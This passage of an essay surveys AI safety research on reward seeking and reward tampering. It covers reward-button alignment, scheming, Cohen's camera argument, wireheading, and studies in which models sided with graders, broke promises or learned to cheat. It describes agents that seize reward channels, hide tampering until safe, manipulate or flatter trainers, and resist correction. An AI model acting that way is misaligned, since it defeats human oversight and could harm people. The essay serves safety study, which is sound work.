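Under the first three premises, the agent places a high value on the press. The fourth connects the press to whatever task the trainer names, so the agent works hard at the task without having to care about the task itself.

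Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, because a person or animal that has had a few doses wants more. He thinks a few presses would be enough to make the agent want more of them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but people reached the moon without millions of attempts because they expected something good to come of it and worked out how to get there. When a commenter brought up animal training, Byrnes replied that a dog that understood English would try to walk on its hind legs for a promised treat. Trainers reward small steps towards the trick only because they can't explain it to the dog.

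These comparisons make it plausible that an agent with foresight could learn from a few presses. Nobody has tested this on the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, because no such agent exists yet.

He also calls this an easy case. A button press is a visible event just before the reward, whereas "being helpful" doesn't happen at a particular moment. As in his billion-dollar example, he assumes that the agent can't steal the button or manipulate the trainer.

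An agent that cares only about having its reward button pressed will do what the trainer checks, which is a serious problem if the trainer can't judge the work. Byrnes considers asking the agent for a better way to give AI systems good motives, and pressing the button if the developers like the answer. But the agent would earn a press for any plan that convinces them, whether or not it would work. Developers could have a second copy of the agent criticise the first copy's plan, and reward whichever copy is more persuasive. Both copies would still gain from controlling the buttons, so they would have reason to cooperate against the people judging them. Byrnes finds the idea "not completely crazy" but expects it to fail.

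One commenter on *Reward button alignment* was more hopeful about an intermediate period. An agent that wants reward might be less likely to have secret long-term goals, and developers might find it easier to manage, especially if training kept it short-sighted.

### Addicts, other buttons and the wire

Another commenter suggested that a smart agent might see its desire for the press as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it, much as people addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it. Byrnes answers that addicts want to quit because they have many other desires. Under premise 3 the agent would lack those, so nothing would compete with its strong desire for the press. He compares this to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal.

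However, new desires could form after the reset. In the example above, the agent comes to value the finished work and even the promise, as well as the press. A third commenter considered this the biggest doubt about the plan. If the agent reflects on what it wants, it might endorse only the presses, or also the things it learned to treat as signs that a press was coming. Byrnes raised a similar worry about his concept edit: useful habits could come to outrank human flourishing.

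The agent could also form a strange idea of what was good about the button press. It might seek the internal state that a press causes, an extreme version of that state, or a world full of things that vaguely resemble presses. Byrnes replies that his agent keeps learning. If it gets someone to press a different red button, it receives no reward. With α at 0.5, a value of 0.875 for "any red button" would drop to 0.44 after one unrewarded press and to 0.11 after three.

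This works for mistakes the agent can repeat, but not if the agent acts on a strange idea once and does something it can't undo, such as rewriting its own values. Byrnes agrees that such cases are hard to predict.

A smart agent would also know that a wire runs from the button to its computer, so it is not obvious why it would care about the button rather than the wire. A very simple agent might be satisfied with a video of the button being pressed, and a smarter one would want a real press. By the same progression, an even smarter one might want a current in the wire, or the number that the computer receives from it.

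Byrnes thinks the agent probably won't want reward itself, though he can't rule it out. He points out that wanting to eat when hungry is different from wanting reward, even though eating leads to reward. Learning about the wire changes the agent's world-model but not its values. Suppose the agent values a button press at 0.875 and has never touched the wire. It would value a plan to cut the wire and connect the ends to a battery at zero or less, because the plan would disable a valuable button. If the agent tried the plan once and got a reward, the plan's value would jump to 0.5, and the agent would want to do it again.

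So the agent could understand the wire perfectly without wanting to use it. But this depends on the agent's design. If its world-model predicts rewards and its planner adds up the predictions, the agent could want to use the wire before it has ever tried it.

### Hiding the press

Developers could avoid the problem of a salient button by hiding the press from the agent. For example, they could pause the agent while they score its email, as in the design described earlier. From the agent's perspective, sending a good email is then immediately satisfying, like swallowing food when hungry. This corresponds to the version of the worked example where the finished work has a value of 0.875.

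Byrnes agrees that an agent that wants to do the task for its own sake would be much better than one that works to get its reward button pressed. He compares the second kind of agent to a person who walks upstairs to get a sweater. The person cares about the sweater and not the stairs, so would happily skip the climb. An agent that cares only about the button press would likewise skip the work if it could.

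He still expects the hidden press to fail, because "the finished work" could mean several things. An email can be true, useful or merely convincing, and the person scoring it can reward only what she notices. Suppose the developers score 100 emails. They give a reward of 1 to the 80 that convince them, of which 60 are true, and 0 to the other 20, of which 5 are true. True emails then get an average reward of 0.92, and false ones 0.57. Whether an email is convincing predicts its reward better than whether it is true, so the agent learns to value seeming to do the task.

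A commenter argued that by the time the agent found out about the button, it would have settled values centred on the task and would refuse to let the button change them. Byrnes agrees that a capable agent would want to keep its values, even if changing them would bring more reward. But an agent that has learned to value seeming to do the task will protect that value instead.

### Avoiding wrong and avoiding getting caught

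Byrnes extends this worry to nearly all current reward functions in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, from July 2025. By scheming he means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible, even if that chance never comes. A behaviourist reward function meant to penalise lying in practice penalises getting caught lying.

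Suppose the robot puts a jigsaw back in its box without asking 40 times. The owner notices 30 times and gives −1. The other 10 times she sees only a clear table and gives +1. The average reward for not asking is −0.5, so a robot that doesn't distinguish the two cases would learn to ask. But its prediction of −0.5 is wrong every time. If it distinguishes the times she will notice from the times she won't, it can predict each reward exactly, and temporal-difference errors push it towards that distinction. With better supervision, the robot would have less evidence that not asking can be rewarded. If the owner caught 39 cases out of 40, it would have only one such example, but it would still have no example of unnoticed rule-breaking being punished.

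The claim that a goal such as solving jigsaws could lead to disaster rests on a separate argument, that almost any goal would be easier to reach with a copy of the agent running free on the internet. The copy could buy computing power for an agent that wants to win games, hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for one that wants reward. Byrnes says this argument is not airtight, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy.

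Developers could set traps that look like chances to misbehave, and punish the agent when it takes one. Byrnes thinks this would teach the agent to recognise traps without removing its desire to misbehave. A prisoner whom guards have repeatedly caught and punished still wants to leave, and would walk out if a riot left the gate open. However, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. For the agent to have a comparable desire, small unnoticed lapses would have to generalise into a wish to escape. Byrnes compares this to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then says he would like to go to space. This generalisation seems to be the least certain step in the argument.

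"Follow the rules" is also a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", and learning algorithms often favour simple lessons. Byrnes replies that these algorithms easily learn exceptions that affect the reward. A program playing *Pac-Man* can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

The strongest criticism Byrnes received concerned AI assistants that help people supervise the agent. He had argued that they would sometimes miss things. A commenter answered that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and complained that Byrnes assumed a flawless adversary and flawed helpers. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written and revised the passage. He kept the narrower claim that the agent would still like to escape if it were sure of getting away with it.

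The same commenter argued that each reward covers acts over a limited period, so it should not reinforce plots that succeed only later. Byrnes replied that his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, so an agent can plan much further ahead than the periods covered in its training. The commenter's objection to the word "doomed" still seems fair, because the argument gives good reasons to expect an agent to care about detection but much weaker reasons to be sure that it would take any chance to escape.

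Another proposal was to make the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar plans by subtracting, say, five standard deviations from its estimate of their reward. A plan with an expected reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would count as −5. If a small, safe trial reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, the plan would count as 7.5. The agent could therefore adopt new plans that a fixed penalty on anything unfamiliar would block. But if the trial also fooled the person scoring it, the agent would only become more confident in a mistaken estimate.

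Today's chatbots don't obviously want to escape, although developers train them with behaviourist rewards. Byrnes's explanation is that most of their abilities come from imitating text, the reinforcement learning in RLHF is weak, and the training rewards short tasks. Because the reinforcement learning is weak, an odd reward model tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. He is less confident about training on automatically checked tasks, which has already produced models that lie and cheat.

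### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that a trained agent will want reward by default. He thinks the word "reward" is misleading and suggests "cognition-updater" instead, because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the press strengthens habits to do with rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. It can predict that if it pressed the button, it would want to press it again and would put less rubbish away, so pressing it is a bad plan by its current values.

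Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get reward need not produce agents that want it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people care more about other things.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration. A person who explored that thoroughly would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently pleasurable drug. A robot that tried every possible action once would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks the theorems have little bearing on real robots.

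He expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, as many people do, but less than about other things. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a world-model. One footnote quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, who thinks the robot might still take control of the button so that nobody could change its values.

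Turner's conclusion is therefore compatible with much of what Byrnes says about the button, and Byrnes thinks they are both right. Turner denies that every agent will want the button pressed, and Byrnes describes how to produce one that does. They disagree more about how hard it is to make an agent want to do the task itself. Byrnes thinks this is harder than Turner probably supposes, because the agent is likely to learn to value seeming to do the task.

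Others reject Turner's thesis more completely. The writer Gwern argues that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites this view and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

Language models are a harder case for Turner than the robot, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before they receive any reward. Thoughts about reward could therefore occur early and grow stronger. Turner wrote that he had not analysed this, but he allowed that varied training might favour such thoughts, because they can help in every task, whereas a habit about rubbish helps in only one.

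*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it is rare at first. Suppose the robot practises 50 chores 20 times each, and thinks "what will she press for?" in one attempt out of 100. A habit specific to washing mugs can gain strength from 20 attempts, while the thought about what she will press for, which applies to every chore, can gain strength from 10. With 500 chores, the mug habit still has 20 attempts, but the general thought has 100.

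Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect the same outcome. Wanting reward is a simple goal. It also gives an agent a direct reason to score well, whereas an agent that secretly wanted something else would first have to work out that scoring well would help it get that.

### Whether language models follow the grader

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models gained high visible scores while failing hidden safety objectives, without any training on those tasks, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models trained to follow a written character still learned to cheat on coding tests when cheating earned reward. Bad habits alone could explain both results. Redwood Research's *Risk from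 fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour in current systems as somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a model trying to perform well in training and tests.

A better test changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers included users because a model trained only on documents about the grader might assume that users had the same preference.

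If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had.

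The next experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so the later models were not simply more responsive to any document.

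The researchers also created a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
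| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. In one example, the late model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that keeping its word would make the tests fail, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

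A model can be sensitive to its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic work in which a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

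This is good evidence that reward does more than instil habits about the task. At least in one large training run, more reinforcement learning made a model care more about what the grader rewarded, sometimes against its developers' wishes. But the tests don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. They also don't settle whether any of these models fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The late o3 checkpoint came close in the promise test, where it usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. But keeping a promise is good behaviour in its own right, so reward was not the only reason to give up the task. That checkpoint seems to care about the grader giving it reward,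 but these tests never gave it a chance to produce the reward signal itself.

### Whether the training would be cruel

Byrnes also has a moral objection to his own recipe. It is wrong to get a person addicted to a drug and then offer doses only in return for obedience, and controlling an agent with a reward button looks similar. He expects a future agent that works like a human brain to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness and moral consideration.

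On reflection, he finds this case less clear-cut than the human one, because developers might, for all he knows, be able to build an agent that looks forward to the press without feeling much distress when it doesn't come. He also thinks the arrangement is too unstable to last, so any moral tragedy would at least be short, though he takes little comfort in this.

His answer to the addiction objection makes the moral problem worse. To stop the agent from wanting to quit, developers would first remove everything else it enjoyed, the step Byrnes compares to clinical depression. An agent that kept its curiosity and other pleasures might have a better life, but its trainer could no longer count on it to work for the button.

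## Agents that take over the source of reward

An agent that works only to get a button pressed could take control of the button instead of doing the work. It could also take over any other part of the reward channel, which is everything physical and human between the trainer's judgment and the number the agent receives. For the kitchen robot, this includes the owner's opinion, her thumb, the button, the wire and a cell of computer memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the number ends up in memory whether a person supplies each reward or a program computes it, so an agent with enough skill and access could change it there.

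### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would have a reason to take over the source of its reward even if its trainers always rewarded the right things. Its example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

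After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's computation. Nothing has come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched, and more experience of the same kind won't show which hypothesis is right. An agent that maximises the number on the box has to improve the world, while one that maximises the number the camera records only has to control what is in front of the lens.

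The agent can test the two hypotheses by writing a number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. Because the camera supplies the reward, the reward will match the number on the paper, and the agent will discard the hypothesis about the box. Trainers can only show that they are pleased by sending a reward, so no observation can prove to the agent that its goal was to please them rather than to get the reward sent.

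The agent also gives up little reward by running the test. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6, the agent has 10,000 steps left, and it thinks the camera hypothesis is only 1 per cent likely. Writing a 1 on the paper takes one step, so the agent loses at most 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is right, every later step can bring 1 instead of 0.6, for a total gain of about 4,000. At 1 per cent likelihood, the expected gain is 40. With five steps left, the expected gain would be 0.02, and the agent would do better to keep working.

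### Six assumptions

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind the argument. He thinks anyone who doubts the conclusion should be able to say which assumption is false.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.** An agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another needs to work out quickly what scores points. Turner's objection is that training instils habits, so a capable agent may never think about reward at all. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. Few people aim to spread their genes, as Turner noted, but Cohen replies that evolution is slow and tests its designs only on real lives. It has had no time to prepare people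 for sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a world-model can test a policy on situations that have never happened.

2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for useful information.** Cohen himself has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

3. **The agent doesn't begin almost certain that reward follows the box.** This fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than "I am on Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and I am rewarded when it records a win". But an agent whose job requires it to understand computers and cameras can form the second kind of hypothesis with little extra effort.

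4. **Testing costs little.** The calculation above ignored the people watching. If the agent expects honest work to earn 6,000 over its remaining steps, a 1 per cent chance that someone sees the paper and switches it off costs 60, which is more than the 40 it hoped to gain. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a safer experiment.

5. **The agent's possible actions include some that would give it lasting control of its reward.** One of the interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, and an agent that can only move chess pieces presumably has no way to do it.

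6. **A much more capable agent would beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.** People might enlist other AI systems as guards. Cohen answers that the guards would also like to control their own rewards, so the strongest agent could offer them the maximum reward forever in return for staying out of the way. This offer would mean little to a guard that cares only about the next hour, though Cohen doubts that weaker guards would make much difference.

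Trainers could try to violate the third assumption by holding up pieces of paper themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen points out that the data would then fit another hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like someone to investigate whether this could work.

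The last two assumptions explain how covering a camera with paper could lead to catastrophe. People would probably switch off an agent that did this, so it would need to stop them from interfering. In a short article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Even if its chance of losing the reward were only one in a million, it would still spend resources to reduce that to one in ten million.

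This last step depends on the agent adding up reward over a very long future and caring about nothing else. An agent with a short horizon or a strong competing desire would have much less reason to build a fortress. The paper is therefore not a forecast about every agent trained on rewards.

### Hutter's teacher and the delusion box

Hutter had discussed the humans who supply an agent's reward well before 2022. He is known for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

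In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may get more reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers". He considers this a general problem that successful AI would cause, since any intelligence superior to people could manipulate them. Yet he expects AIXI to leave its own reward circuit alone, because hacking it would probably not help AIXI survive. He compares this to the way most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

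Hutter took the same view in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where he imagined putting AIXI in charge of a humanoid robot and releasing it into society. His list of behaviours to investigate includes manipulating or threatening the teacher. He answers "Likely no" to whether the robot would hack its reward system, because it would then die and collect little reward, but he refers readers to a paper that argues otherwise.

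In that paper, from 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. Reward is one of those observations, so a reinforcement learning agent can set it to 1 permanently. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a device, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has the device but doesn't use it. Using the device is worth more than p per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without the device. The agent will therefore use it at the latest when

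p > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ at 0.6, this happens at about 71 per cent.

Ring and Orseau apply the same test to three other agents. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the device to forge evidence of success. An agent that aims to predict its observations uses it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge does not use the device consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it created itself.

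*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) connects the device to wireheading, a term that comes from rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. But the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world, which weakens Hutter's comparison with hard drugs. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent has something to lose. In the special case they work through, the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like one whose only task is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact. They present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

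Hutter objected in 2012 that an agent that hacked its reward would die. The agent in the 2022 paper secures its survival as part of the plan, so the objection no longer applies.

According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) compares an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its game score to one that gets its reward from a person and may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a case where AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button when they like what it does. AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what they want, and it might behave well during training while planning to take the button after deployment.

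### Judging tampering by present values

An agent that rates plans by its present values may have no reason to tamper with its reward, like the robot that valued a button press and rejected a plan to connect the button's wire to a battery. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a similar design principle called "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). The agent predicts what a plan would lead to and scores the result with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function.

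Suppose the camera by the living-room door gives a reward of 1 for an image of a tidy room and 0.1 for an untidy one. The robot considers rewriting the reward function so that it always returns 1, and leaving the toys on the floor. An agent that predicts its future rewards expects 1 from this plan. Under current reward function (current-RF) optimization, the robot applies the existing function to the expected image of toys on the floor and gets 0.1, so it does better by tidying up.

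Suppose the robot considers taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. The existing function would give the expected image a score of 1, so the robot has no reason to reject the plan. Current-RF optimization protects the reward function but not its inputs, and the paper in front of Cohen's camera changes those inputs. The designer could apply the function to the robot's beliefs about the room instead of the image, if she could locate those beliefs among its activations. When people train the reward function with their feedback, the agent can also interfere with that feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as another way to corrupt the function.

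Byrnes's button-trained agent shows another limit of the reply, because its present values give it a reason to take control of the button even though they give it no reason to touch the wire. In *Reward button alignment*, he suggests that such an agent might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. It might also build more buttons connected to itself. He expects it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity, if it could, to prevent interference. He can't say which of these it would choose, because that depends on how its value function generalises to new situations.

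An agent that valued the clean kitchen itself would reject any of these plans that didn't lead to a clean kitchen. So the reply is convincing for an agent that has learned the intended goal, but not for one that has learned to value some part of the reward channel.

The agent does not have to plan Cohen's experiment for it to take place. If a visitor leaves a birthday card with a large 1 on it in front of the camera, the agent receives a reward of 1 and now has a reason to put a card there itself.

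### The inert button and the secret tokens

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes at length, Bostrom proposed two ways to make an agent prefer cooperation. In the first, the designer gives the agent the goal that nobody should ever press a particular red button in a bunker. The button does nothing. The agent has reason to cooperate as long as it believes the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves its principal, the person it works for, than if it rebels. It never has to find out whether anyone has pressed the button. An agent that could seize the bunker and guard the button itself would no longer have this reason to cooperate.

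The second proposal replaces the button with secret reward tokens, which are long numbers that the designer generates before building the agent and stores where people can quickly destroy them. The agent values receiving the numbers, so it can't satisfy itself by rewiring its own reward circuit. People hand over tokens at a steady rate while the agent cooperates. The first token provides 99 per cent of all the utility the agent could ever get, the second provides 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. A plot that would bring a thousand tokens next year is therefore worth almost nothing to the agent compared with the next token.

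Bostrom claims that the agent would always cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried less than a 1 per cent risk. His figures are barely sufficient if losing a token ends the supply. If the remaining utility is 1 and the next token provides 0.99 of it, an agent that cooperates at a 1 per cent risk gets at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from that token alone. An agent that rebels at a 2 per cent risk gets at most 0.98, even if success brings it all the remaining utility.

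The margin is 0.0001, and an unreliable trainer can easily use it up. As Bostrom acknowledges, the trainer might change his mind, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or fall ill. Once these possibilities raise the risk of cooperating just above 1.01 per cent, the next token alone no longer outweighs rebellion. This calculation leaves out the later tokens. If the agent expects to go on cooperating at the same risk, the value of cooperation is

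V = (1 − risk) × (0.99 + 0.01V)

and V stays above 0.98 until the risk reaches about 1.98 per cent. A trainer who fails to deliver one token in 50 would still be too unreliable.

The scheme also depends on the agent believing that rebellion is risky, and a more capable agent would have less reason to believe this. After three tokens, only a millionth of the original utility remains, so even a weak desire for something else could outweigh all future tokens.

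Byrnes thinks the proposals are dated, because nobody can simply give a modern AI system a final goal. He would keep the tokens but train an agent to value them, as it would learn to value a button press. Several people could each hold a key, and releasing a token would require some minimum number of those keys. Even then, he considers the scheme only marginally better than a button on a wall.

### Sealed rooms, pessimists and imitators

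Other designs try to make one of Cohen's assumptions false. A short horizon makes the experiment not worth running and leaves the agent less time to gain control, though the agent may be able to interfere with the clock. If the agent cares only about reward in the next hour but can break the clock in an hour and a half, the hour it cares about may never end. Cohen says a designer should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock rather than to conquer the world.

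In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) pursue a design that Cohen describes in the interview as a sealed room containing the agent and a human operator. The agent can only display text, which the operator reads and rewards. The episode ends before the door opens, and the agent tries to maximize only the reward within that episode. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because its memory isn't limited to the period over which it maximizes reward.

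The agent might manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to make him do anything after he leaves. Cohen expects the damage to be limited to the operator's brain, so developers could adjust the system until its answers were useful. However, the agent can help the outside world only through what the operator has understood. The design also depends on engineers building a truly sealed room.

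A pessimistic agent keeps many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome any plausible model predicts. If it is pessimistic enough, at least one model will predict disaster for a plan as unusual as seizing control of its reward. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act, and it learns from the result. Cohen argues that the agent will eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor would, and he expects it to do better.

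He would prefer developers to build imitators and avoid reward maximisers altogether. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator would have to make an enormous prediction error to do so.

Quantilization is a compromise between the two. The agent imitates only a person's best performances, such as the top tenth. A stricter cut-off improves performance but can undo the safety. Suppose the agent's model of a person gives some bizarre act a one-in-a-million chance, only because it can't rule the act out. If the agent selects from the best one in a trillion, that act is common enough to qualify. Cohen warns that the agent is then optimising again.

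Replacing rewards with examples of human behaviour may not remove the problem either. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches people act, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that goal. It may infer that they were looking after their own welfare. But their actions also reliably caused records of their behaviour to appear in the agent's computer, so the agent could conclude that they were trying to produce those records and take over the computer to keep them coming. Cohen thinks agents may find this hypothesis less plausible than its counterpart in reinforcement learning.

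### When retraining stops working

Developers usually respond to a bad reward by switching the agent off, correcting the reward and retraining. Silver and Sutton expect this to keep working, but Byrnes expects it to fail against an agent that plans around it.

The temporal-difference rule helps to explain why. Suppose the kitchen robot values a plan to snatch the button at 0.8, but each time it snatches the button, the owner takes it back before the robot can press it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the plan's value drops to 0.4 after the first failure and 0.2 after the second, so a few failures are enough to make the robot less likely to try the plan again.

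But if the robot locks the owner out of the house first and then presses the button, it receives a reward of 1 and the plan's value rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The owner can no longer correct the robot, and the learning algorithm reinforces the behavior she would want to correct. An agent that can predict her reaction will also avoid the early failures that would have warned her. Cohen similarly argues that an agent that does anything suspicious before it has secured control risks being shut down, so visible tampering would be a poor way to get long-term reward.

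This limits what developers can learn from a record of successful corrections. If they have caught and fixed 50 attempts to tamper, they know they can handle agents that make detectable attempts. But they can't use the record to distinguish an agent waiting for a safe opportunity from one with no wish to tamper, because neither would add to it. Retraining remains useful while agents are too weak or too careless to hide their tampering, and the failures developers find during that time may help them prepare for more capable agents.

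### A model that learned to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

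Further training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Retraining can therefore fix the behaviour developers look at and leave the rest. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear, so the spread depended partly on whether training presented cheating as acceptable. Because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the study is better evidence about the consequences of cheating than about how often it would arise.

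The program that scores a coding task plays much the same role as the button, because it turns a judgment of the agent's work into a number. The cheating model got scores it hadn't earned, but the owner of a fooled scorer still controls it and can replace it the next day. An agent that seized the button would also have to keep the owner from taking it back, and the model in Anthropic's study never secured a permanent supply of reward.

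Cohen doubted that agents too weak to take over the world would cause similar trouble on a smaller scale, because people would switch them off and the agents would lose their long-term reward. But the cheating model didn't need to consider long-term reward, because cheating earned reward on each task and training therefore strengthened it. Agents far too weak to satisfy Cohen's assumptions can thus still learn to cheat a scorer.

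## Agents that win approval without earning it

An agent that gets its reward from a person can influence that person instead of tampering with the button, the wire or the computer's memory. The kitchen robot's owner presses the button because she is pleased, and the learning algorithm receives exactly the number she meant to send, but she had no good reason to be pleased.

### Mistakes, flattery and changed minds

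Sometimes the trainer makes a mistake. The robot puts half the mugs in the dishwasher and hides the other half, still dirty, at the back of a cupboard. The owner sees a clear table and presses the reward button. If she opened the cupboard, she would want to take the reward back.

Flattery can work even on a trainer who knows all the facts. The owner tells the robot how she shouted at her brother for losing a piece of the jigsaw, and asks whether she was right to. The robot says yes, and she presses the reward button because she enjoys the answer.

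An agent can also change what the trainer wants. Suppose the robot spends the summer remarking on how relaxed a house feels with toys on the floor, and by autumn the owner agrees. She now rewards the robot for leaving the living room in a state that would have annoyed her in spring. Showing her the room again wouldn't help, because the reward is correct by her current standards.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

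An agent that is still learning what to want from its trainer while it acts may have a reason to steer the lesson. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the learning process as a rule, ρ, that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations:

P(R | h, ρ)

The agent tries to score well under whatever reward function it ends up learning. The learning process is riggable if the average reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on how it acts. For example, suppose a robot's owner would want the toys in their box in autumn with probability 0.9, but a summer of persuasion by the robot would lower this to 0.3. Satisfying her earns the robot 5 if she wants the toys boxed and 10 if she wants them on the floor, which takes no work. The robot expects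 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 if it stays quiet and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 if it persuades her.

In an uninfluenceable process, facts that the agent can't change determine the right reward function, and the history only helps the agent find out what those facts are:

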